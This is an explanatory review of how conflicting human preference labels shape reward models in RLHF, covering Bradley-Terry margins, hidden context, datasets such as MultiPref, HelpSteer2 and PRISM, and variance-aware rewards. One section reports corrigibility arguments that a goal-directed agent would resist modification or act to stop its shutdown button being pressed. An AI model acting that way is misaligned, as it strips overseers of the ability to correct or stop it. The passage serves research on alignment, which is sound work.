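# Inconsistent and context-dependent human preference labels in reward modeling

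## How comparisons become a score and a score becomes behaviour

Reward modeling is a way of training language models on human judgement. People compare two responses to the same prompt and record which is better. A neural network learns to predict those verdicts by giving each response a numerical score, and developers then train a language model to write responses that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and many later systems use some version of their method.

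Annotators disagree with one another and with themselves. Their answers shift with the order of the responses, the wording of the question and the standard they have in mind. The reward model still gives each response a single score, and the disagreement's effect on that score depends on fairly mechanical details of how labels become scores.

### One prompt, two responses

In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert uses the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." Response A attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B attributes it to how light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". An annotator reads both and picks A. That choice, stored with the prompt and the two responses, is a preference label.

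A preference label contains very little information. Annotators often answer on a graded scale, such as the eight-point one in Anthropic's early work on Claude, which ran from "A much better" to "B much better". Lambert's *Preference Data* points out that developers still reduce these answers to a binary signal before training the reward model. The label is then the same whether the annotator strongly preferred one response or could barely choose between them. The preferred response may also be wrong, because an annotator who sees two wrong answers still picks one.

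The reward model, a network that developers train on these labels, takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a number. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a six-billion-parameter GPT-3 and trained it on comparisons of responses to about 33,000 prompts. To speed up labeling, their annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

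The last stage produces the policy, the language model that people will actually use. It starts as a copy of a model that developers have already fine-tuned on human-written answers. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Without any restraint this would drive the policy towards whatever text happens to score highest, including text unlike anything the annotators compared, where the score means very little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training maximizes the average of

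$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the score, $\pi$ the probability under the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ the price of drift. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, hence the common name "KL penalty". Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made response A ten times as probable as it was. The penalty on A is then 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, to set against whatever A gains in score over the responses it displaces. (The ideal solution has a closed form, in which each response's starting probability grows by a factor exponential in its score.)

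Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N, a developer samples N responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods favour high-scoring responses over those the starting model would ordinarily give, and optimization pressure is how strongly they do so. It increases with a larger N or a smaller $\beta$. Both methods optimize a proxy, a learned score that stands in for what people want.

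### From a split vote to a reward margin

To get from binary labels to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

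The difference $r(x,A) - r(x,B)$ is the reward margin. A margin of zero predicts an even split, and a large positive margin predicts that nearly everyone picks A. Human judgement does not require this formula, which Lambert describes as a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and stayed in use.

Training then searches for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. For a single label, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, the loss is

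$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.693 when the margin is zero. It falls to 0.127 if the reward model scores the chosen response 2 higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.127 if it scores the rejected response 2 higher. Because confident mistakes produce a large loss, conflicting labels keep the model from learning a large margin in either direction.

Now suppose 100 annotators compare A with B, and 60 choose A. For a margin $d$ the average loss is $-0.6\log\sigma(d) - 0.4\log\sigma(-d)$. Its derivative is $\sigma(d) - 0.6$, so the loss bottoms out where $\sigma(d) = 0.6$. Solving for the margin gives

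$$d = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$$

An 80/20 split gives a score margin of ln 4, about 1.39, and a 99/1 split gives about 4.6. A unanimous vote has no finite solution, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Something else has to stop that growth, such as a short training run or an extra term that discourages large scores. Real networks also share their parameters across thousands of prompts, so they rarely fit any one pair exactly. Where a dataset has only one label per pair, no single pair can show a 60/40 split, so the network can only learn one from similar pairs with opposing labels.

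The margin of 0.405 reflects only the split, not its cause. It would be the same if 60 people firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, if all 100 are wavering and would each pick A six times in ten, or if everyone prefers A for accuracy and B for friendliness, and 60 of them happened to be thinking about accuracy. These are very different situations for anyone deciding what the language model should write. The policy also may not reproduce the 60/40 split. If best-of-N draws A and B as its candidates, it always keeps A, even though only 60% of the votes favoured it.

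### Measuring how much annotators agree

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% among the annotators who produced their training data, and 77.3% among a separate group who did not. Those figures look less comfortable once one remembers that two people tossing coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

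$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated from how often each annotator uses each label. If both annotators choose the first response half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. An observed agreement of 70% then gives a kappa of (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. On the same assumption about chance, the 72.6% from InstructGPT corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. Kappa is sensitive to this assumption. If both annotators choose the first response 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 68%, and an observed agreement of 70% gives a kappa of only 0.06.

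These agreement rates don't determine reward margins. If every pair in a dataset split about 84 to 16, two randomly drawn annotators would agree about 73% of the time. They would also agree about 73% of the time if 45% of the pairs were unanimous and the rest were coin flips. An ideal reward model would learn moderate margins for every pair in the first dataset, but in the second it would learn huge margins for the unanimous pairs and zero margins for the rest.

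Used this way, both measures describe inter-rater disagreement, where different people label the same item differently. Within-rater inconsistency, where one person gives conflicting labels to the same or an equivalent item, also lowers them, but isolating its effect requires the same person to answer twice.

### Visible and hidden context

Differences in the prompt explain some apparent conflicts between labels. If the example prompt were changed to "Explain to a five-year-old why the sky is blue", annotators might well prefer a plainer answer to the one about Rayleigh scattering. A reward model can easily represent both preferences, because its score depends on the prompt as well as the response. The prompt is visible context, meaning that it affects the label and the reward model also receives it as input.

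Hidden context is information that affects the label but is not part of the reward model's input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the term and formalizes it by letting the value of a response $a$ depend on both $a$ and a hidden variable $z$. The training data then show only how often $a$ beats another response $b$ when all the values of $z$ are mixed together. In the paper's example, a company's chatbot helps high-school students with college admissions. Users say, among other things, whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, and most users come from high-income families. If the high-income share is 80%, the paper's illustrative figure, and everyone answers honestly according to their own needs, the labels split 80/20 against mentioning the grant. The ideal margin is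 then 1.39 against mentioning it, and RLHF trains the chatbot to bring it up less, even with the students who rely on it.

Hidden context can come from who the annotator is, which criterion they applied, or noise in their judgement, which Siththaranjan and colleagues model as random error added to a stable underlying value. Even the day of the week counts if it affects people's choices and the reward model has no access to the date. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when the data contains hidden context, the standard loss ranks responses by their average chance of beating the alternatives, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count.

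Ouyang and colleagues changed the labeling criterion while developing InstructGPT. Annotators put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If the two sets of labels were pooled, they would conflict over harmful requests, and nothing in the prompts or responses would explain why. The researchers also ran a small test of how much the choice of annotators mattered. They divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the group left out. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of preferences from annotators in the training groups and 69.6% from those in the held-out group. Who did the labeling therefore mattered a little among these annotators, but one company had hired and instructed them all for one job, and the gap could easily be wider in other populations.

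What is hidden from the reward model depends on the developer's choices. Adding the criterion or the annotator's identity to the model's input makes that information visible, but does not guarantee that the model will use it.

### What a single score settles and what it leaves open

For any one prompt, the scores always produce a consistent ranking, so if A outscores B and B outscores C, then A outscores C. People's preferences, however, can form a cycle. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference learning methods, note that cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, by 60/40 each time. The score differences around the cycle must add up to zero, and the best fit makes each difference zero, so all three responses tie despite the clear majority in each comparison.

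This consistency comes from the format and is not evidence that people's preferences are consistent. A reward model trained on random labels would also rank the responses to each prompt without contradiction. The theoretical justification for using one number is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947, which shows that preferences obeying certain axioms, including transitivity, behave as if they maximized a single utility function. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert argues that essentially none of those axioms hold for RLHF labels, since preferences drift, depend on framing, are sometimes cyclic and have many dimensions. That claim is sweeping, because how badly the axioms fail is an empirical question and the answer varies a good deal between datasets.

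Across prompts the score has far more freedom. It can reward brevity in answers about the weather and thoroughness in answers about tax, or caution after one phrasing of a question and boldness after another phrasing that means the same thing. This makes it harder to say whether the reward model has a coherent objective, meaning one fixed ranking of outcomes that accounts for choices in every context. If an "outcome" can include the exact wording of the prompt, every scoring function meets this definition. The definition is useful only when outcomes have a description that stays the same from prompt to prompt, such as "the user ends up with a true belief".

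There is also something the labels cannot settle however many of them a developer collects. Because each label compares responses to the same prompt, the loss depends only on differences within that prompt. Give the two sky responses scores of 1.405 and 1, or of −7.595 and −8, and the loss is exactly the same. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two scoring functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt:

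$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$$

They show that equivalent functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy under the drift penalty. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows more generally that no amount of preference data can distinguish two reward functions that induce the same preferences. To handle a version of this problem in practice, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their scores by one constant before reinforcement learning, so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. This sets a zero point for the model as a whole but does not remove the arbitrary differences between prompts' offsets that arise in training.

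Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine how scores should compare across prompts. This matters little for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, but it matters when a developer compares scores across prompts. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses each, from which a developer wants to keep five responses for further training. Taking the best response to each prompt keeps one per prompt, while taking the five highest scores overall keeps two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Adding 1 to all four scores for the fifth prompt would leave every comparison within that prompt unchanged, so the new scores would fit the labels equally well, but the top five overall would then include all four of that prompt's responses. *Poolwise* (2026), an evaluation of reward models for this kind of selection, reports that re-centring real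 scores separately for each of 378 prompts changed no ranking within a prompt.

Tasks of varying length raise a related difficulty. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that adding a constant to the reward can change which behaviour is best in these tasks while leaving the preferences identical. A reward of −1 per step favours finishing quickly and a reward of +1 per step favours taking longer, yet both give the same comparisons between stretches of equal length. These difficulties depend partly on how labels are collected. Labels are usually collected one prompt at a time, but in the formal treatment in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), the two responses in a comparison need not share a prompt.

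### Three outcomes and four questions

Whether training on human labels produces a coherent objective matters for whether the resulting system is corrigible, meaning that it lets people modify it or shut it down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long argued that a capable agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist modification, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody changes it. Raemon (2025), in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, reposts a recent version of this argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a more formal version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Its assumptions include transitive preferences that do not depend on which other options are on offer, and indifference to whether the agent has tampered with its own shutdown button. An agent that meets all the assumptions, and prefers what it expects to happen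 if nobody presses the button, will reliably act to stop anyone pressing it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that no single scalar reward can secure all five of its criteria for corrigibility across the environments it considers, so it proposes separate rewards in a strict order of priority. Thorstad objects that getting from such arguments to catastrophe requires substantial further premises, for instance about the agent's goals, which could include respect for people's wishes. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to build a corrigible version of nearly any goal. All of this work concerns agents that have something like a stable goal, and it is unclear whether training on human labels produces one. The labels break some of the assumptions, although the reward model restores transitivity within each prompt by construction. The policy is a separate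 network, which may or may not acquire a goal resembling the reward model's score.

Conflicting labels can affect a policy in three ways, and one dataset can easily produce all three. If prompts say who is asking, the reward model can learn a context-dependent objective, favouring Rayleigh scattering for the physics student and a plainer explanation for the child, and a policy trained on its scores can do the same. If prompts say nothing about the reader and the labels split 60 to 40, the reward model may learn an average, with one modest margin in favour of the majority's choice for everybody. The labels may also contain a slight tilt that nobody intended, such as a preference for longer answers, which optimization amplifies into a systematic bias. Errors that point in different directions on different prompts tend to cancel in a network that shares its parameters across all of them, but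 a tilt that points the same way on most prompts gives the policy an easy, general way to raise its score.

Telling them apart takes four questions:

- What varied between the labels that conflict: the annotator, the occasion, the wording, the order, the criterion?
- Did the reward model receive that thing as input?
- What did the reward model learn from the conflict?
- What did optimization then do with it?

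Studies often stop at the annotators' labels or the reward model's scores, so the effect of optimization is the question that most often lacks a direct answer. A reward margin of 0.405 might make the policy barely more likely to produce a response, or make it produce that response every time, and it is impossible to tell which from the labels alone.

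## Annotators who disagree about the same pair: MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Early RLHF papers usually reported disagreement as a single agreement rate, if they reported it at all. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported that labelers comparing machine-written summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time, and that the project's researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues reported a similar rate, 72.6%, two years later. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced the HH-RLHF dataset, reported lower average agreement, about 63%, between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. If chance agreement is 50%, that is a kappa of 0.26. Anthropic had chosen its regular workers for the quality of the conversations they wrote and did not screen them for agreement.

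Developers who collected several labels per pair usually took a majority vote. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using the most common label from three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. We would expect this gain if labelers share the same judgement and each label is a noisy measurement of it. Voting is harder to defend when people want different things, because it discards both the minority's preference and the size of the minority. For years public datasets came with one label per pair, so outsiders could not check how often annotators' preferences differed.

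In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) published the individual annotators' labels for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with help from the datasets' creators. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, with four annotators for each pair. Each annotator chooses the better response or calls a tie, and marks whether the better one is slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators for each pair. They score each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5 instead of comparing the two directly. Zhang and colleagues treat a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

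A pair counts as a diverging preference if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. The quadratically weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. A value of 0.268 means the average squared gap between annotators was 73% of what randomly matched answers would give.

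MultiPref's higher rate of disagreement does not show that its annotators were more prone to disagree, because the two datasets asked different questions and the chance of finding a dissenter grows with the number of annotators. If every pair split the population 80/20 and nobody called a tie, three annotators would fail to be unanimous on 48% of pairs and four on 59%.

### Taste or error

Zhang and colleagues read 100 pairs with diverging preferences from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). A disagreement could have several causes, so the categories' shares add up to more than 100%.

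Length was the most common cause of disagreement, present in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. One MultiPref prompt asks "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response discusses style and personal preference in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Formatting divided annotators in 20% and 32% of cases, respectively. In 20% and 22%, the prompt was underspecified and each response answered a legitimate reading of it. Given the instruction "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described itself in the first person and the other printed a command prompt. Refusals caused disagreement mainly in MultiPref, where both responses were refusals in 20% of the diverging pairs.

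Errors in the responses, such as invented facts, were a cause in only 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Zhang and colleagues attribute over 75% of the disagreement to things reasonable people differ on, such as length, complexity and how to interpret vague prompts. They therefore reject the usual assumption that disagreement is mostly noise.

Differences in taste probably account for a large share of the disagreement, but the taxonomy does not set an upper limit on how much is noise. It records how the two responses differed, so it can't distinguish an annotator who dislikes long answers from one who chose carelessly between a long answer and a short one. Four different people judged each MultiPref pair, so the labels also can't show whether any of them would have given the same answer again.

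Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists use a shared rubric to rate 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts on eight factors. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from the responses themselves, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the common minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm. Some were consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, which random slips would not produce. In interviews, they described different clinical priorities: putting safety first, keeping the person engaged, or attending to cultural background. Averaging their scores would produce a position that none of them holds. Three people are too few to show how common such disagreement is, but the study shows that it can persist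 despite training and shared instructions.

Annotators can also agree on the wrong label. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. If every annotator makes that mistake, the agreement rate goes up.

### What reward models learn from a split vote

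The largest majority four annotators can reach without being unanimous is three to one. A calibrated Bradley-Terry model, whose probabilities match people's actual choices, would predict 75% for that split, a reward margin of ln 3, or about 1.10. Four votes are a small sample, so the estimate for the wider population should be less extreme. If all population shares are equally likely beforehand, the expected share is 67% after a three-to-one vote and 83% after a unanimous one. A calibrated model that could recognize contested pairs would therefore give them probabilities noticeably closer to 50% than it gives unanimous pairs.

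Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models built on Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained one version on majority labels and another on every annotator's label as a separate example. They then averaged the probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher, using roughly 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
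|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Agreed tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

The MultiPref model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident about contested pairs than about agreed ones. Its average confidence on contested pairs was 0.798, above the 75% that the most lopsided contested vote could justify. Training on all labels lowered this to a plausible 0.663, but confidence on agreed pairs fell to 0.669, which is far too low for pairs on which no annotator rejected the majority's choice. The resulting model was about equally unsure whether or not annotators agreed. On HelpSteer2, confidence was three or four points lower on contested pairs than on agreed ones, which is the right direction but much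 too small a difference. In all four columns, confidence was higher on pairs with significant preferences on both sides than on contested pairs in general, though with only 74 and 69 such pairs the differences could be chance.

Part of the excess confidence comes from voting. If a share $p$ of the population prefers A and three annotators vote, the majority label favours A with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

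For $p = 0.8$ this is 0.896. A model trained on the majority labels of many similar pairs should learn a margin of 2.15, compared with 1.39 from the individual labels. The margin grows because majority voting replaces the share of people who prefer A with the probability that A wins the vote, which is more lopsided.

Models trained on all labels still fail to separate contested pairs from agreed ones, and voting does not explain why. A reward model is given the text but not the vote counts. Suppose half of the pairs in a dataset split 95/5, the other half split 55/45, and the network can't separate the two halves using the text. Its best prediction is 75% for every pair. The favoured response does win 75% of the votes overall, so the model is perfectly calibrated on average, even though its predictions don't show where people disagree. Average calibration is a much easier test than identifying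 contested pairs, which may be why *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* could report that reward models trained only on helpfulness labels were very well calibrated. Anthropic had also dropped every comparison in which the worker chose the weakest available strength of preference.

The agreed ties suggest a further reason. Every model was less confident on them than on other pairs, so the models had learned something about when two responses are close. But the responses in contested pairs often differ clearly. For example, one is long and the other short, and some people prefer each, but a modest majority consistently prefers the same kind. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) found that all the groups of annotators it compared in MultiPref leaned towards the more verbose response. A network can learn that preference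 from thousands of pairs and then apply it most confidently where the lengths differ most, which may be where annotators split. This mechanism is a guess, since none of these experiments examined the networks' internals.

Even a perfectly calibrated reward model would not make the policy reproduce the annotators' split. Under the drift penalty described earlier, the ideal policy multiplies the starting odds of A against B by $e^{d/\beta}$, where $d$ is the reward margin. A three-to-one vote gives $d = \ln 3$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, so the policy would almost never produce the response that one annotator in four preferred unless that response started out much more likely than the other. If the two responses started out equally likely, the policy would reproduce the vote only if $\beta$ were 1.

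### Giving the score a spread

Predicting two numbers instead of one can help a reward model distinguish annotators who agree on a weak preference from annotators who strongly disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained a model that gives each response a mean reward and a variance, treating the reward as normally distributed across annotators. They used fixed cut-offs to convert the difference between two rewards into an annotator's answer. A difference within 0.5 of zero is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and one beyond 1.5 is a significant preference. The model predicts a probability for each answer and is trained to match the proportion of annotators who gave it. A pair looks contested when the two means are close together compared with the spreads.

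The researchers scored this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair is rated as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small margin between the two responses' scores as a sign of disagreement. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels scored 0.458, and the mean-and-variance model scored 0.615. On HelpSteer2, a related model that predicts the whole distribution of 1-to-5 scores reached 0.648, against 0.489 for the best Bradley-Terry version. The mean-and-variance model chose the annotators' preferred response on MultiPref about as often as the majority-trained model did (66.4% against 66.3%). An earlier version of the idea, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, did so only 53.3% of the time.

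An AUROC of 0.615 still means the wrong order in nearly four comparisons out of ten. That is accurate enough to search for divisive examples in bulk, but not to trust on a single pair. Zhang and colleagues ran such a search on WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to real users' prompts. Of the 50 prompts that the score-distribution model rated most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge favoured the complying response every time. A model trained to refuse whenever some users would want it to will therefore lose points on prompts that people disagree about.

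Adding a variance also creates a mathematical problem. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that labels recording only which response won can't determine the means and variances, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. (The fixed cut-offs in Zhang and colleagues' model prevent this, since doubling would push slight preferences past the cut-off for significant ones.) Fang and colleagues fix the scale by also using the probability that each response's quality clears a low bar and the probability that it clears a high bar. With the bars at 0 and 1, a response that clears them with probabilities of 84% and 50% has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the probabilities are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2, so people differ more about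 the response.

They report better reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets, and better results after both reinforcement learning and best-of-N. Theirs is one of the few studies here to trace the effects of disagreement through to the policy. But the labels for the two bars came from other reward models or language-model judges, and it is not obvious that these labels reflect how much people disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead trains an ensemble of reward models to reproduce the share of annotators who prefer each response.

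### Filtering and clarifying

Many developers try to remove the conflict before training. NVIDIA's original release of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with high disagreement, which is why Zhang and colleagues had to ask for them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious clean-up, which started with 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. For each pair in the first stage, a language model noted how controversial the question was, what a good response should have, and how to judge that pair. Human annotators checked these notes, looked up facts with a search engine when needed, and labeled a trusted set. Language models then labeled more pairs by following the human examples. The second stage involved no people. The pipeline kept any pair whose existing label matched a confident prediction from the current reward model, and language models checked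 the rest.

This worked well by the usual measures. Liu and colleagues' best eight-billion-parameter model, trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks they used. A guideline can also remove a source of hidden context by telling every annotator which standard to apply, and a reward model can often infer that standard from the prompt. Collecting separate labels for helpfulness and safety follows the same logic. But someone has to choose the standard, and here a language model drafted it. Keeping the labels that a reward model already agrees with also favours whatever majority pattern it has learned. Benchmarks that score models on picking a designated winner would not detect this bias. When Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier Skywork reward model on MultiPref, it scored 0.494 at identifying contested pairs, no better than guessing.

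It is also unclear how much filtering is necessary. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on building engaging chat models, describes reward models trained on all the labels from three annotators, including conflicting ones. On test items where the three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from about 67% before training to between 71% and 72%. On test items with one randomly chosen label, it stayed around 59% for one type of model and rose to 61.5% for the other. Conflicting labels seem to have harmed evaluation more than training.

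Which pairs annotators find ambiguous can depend on how they are asked to judge them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students re-label 720 items from HH-RLHF, with two students per item. The students picked the same option 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. Dropping the most ambiguous items, about 13% of the total, raised kappa to 0.64. But the same students also rated the responses one at a time, and the ambiguous items in the two formats overlapped by only about a quarter, so a filter would have discarded mostly different items depending on the format.

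Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, object to picking a single winning response. The year of Malaysia's independence, in their example, is 1957 if one means the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if one means the formation of Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A vote makes one answer the target and treats the other as a mistake. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses, with three people per prompt marking each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), most raters accepted at least two responses, so choosing a single winner would have discarded an answer that the majority found acceptable.

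The 79% figure is weak evidence of distinct cultural readings. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, about 65%. If each participant had accepted responses at random at that rate, two or more responses would have won majority support on about 81% of prompts. The figure therefore mostly reflects how lenient people are when they can accept every response. This objection doesn't apply to the independence example, which depends on what the question means rather than on a count. A Bradley-Terry model trained on individual labels could also give both years nearly equal scores. The second answer is lost when developers take a majority vote before training or keep only the top response afterwards.

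### Who the annotators are

Filtering and voting assume a fixed group of annotators. Researchers can change the group with MultiPref, because each pair has two labels from ordinary crowdworkers and two from screened experts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs.

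The 9.2% could come entirely from differences between individuals rather than between the two groups. Suppose experts and crowdworkers have identical tastes, and on every pair 80% of each group prefers one response and 20% the other. If two people are drawn from each group, then among pairs where both experts agree and both crowdworkers agree, the two groups will prefer opposite responses 11% of the time. Expertise clearly does not produce consensus, since Jha also found that the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as disagreement.

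Findeis and colleagues offer better evidence that the groups differ. They had a language model mark which response in each pair showed more of a given trait, such as verbosity, and compared those marks with people's choices. Their measure, called strength, is Cohen's kappa multiplied by the share of pairs in which one response clearly shows more of the trait. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that annotators tend to choose the response with more of the trait. For verbosity on MultiPref, it was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert labels and 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels. The two sets within each group never differed by more than 0.02 on any trait, so the gap between experts and non-experts is probably real. Both groups still prefer longer responses, and a reward model trained on either group's labels would learn to reward length, though somewhat less steeply with the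 experts' labels. GPT-4 Turbo's labels for the same pairs had the highest strength for verbosity, at 0.38.

Those differences did not change the order when Jha ranked six language models by expert labels and then by crowd labels. Switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, however, and Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing places. Reward-model training uses labels pair by pair, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that the differences would not affect training. Jha did not train a reward model to measure that effect.

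Preferences about tone vary more between datasets than preferences about verbosity. Findeis and colleagues compared Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on anonymous responses, with PRISM, a collection of conversations about controversial and value-laden subjects from a demographically diverse group. Both sets of annotators favoured longer, more confident and more factually correct responses, but PRISM's participants preferred more polite and less casual language. The people and the topics both differed between the two datasets, and the same person may well want a casual answer about football and a polite one about abortion. A reward model's input ordinarily includes the topic but no information about the annotator.

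## Annotators who contradict themselves: PRISM and PluriHarms

Annotators may disagree partly because some of them would not give the same answer twice, but in most preference datasets nobody rates the same item again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two existing datasets for accidental repeats and near-repeats. They conclude that many ratings don't record a preference, and that developers should identify the ones that do before debating how to combine them.

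In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models. Each participant's opening message got up to four answers, each from a different model. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers at every turn. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. These are not preference labels because they rate users' requests rather than a model's responses, but developers need similar judgements to decide what a model should refuse.

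### Repeats that nobody planned

Ghafouri and colleagues converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. In PRISM, they paired prompts whose embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, so they lowered the threshold to 0.7. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's ratings of the two prompts differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (20%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (36%).

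Both rates include differences that aren't contradictions. In 71 of the 136 PRISM pairs, people gave different scores to different responses, which is how ratings are meant to work. The other 65 pairs had identical responses, but only 44 of those also came from the same model. The 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues expect the prompts in four of those pairs to differ in harm. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each seed prompt, from benign to plainly harmful, and kept at most two in the final set, so two prompts that closely resemble each other were probably written to differ in harm.

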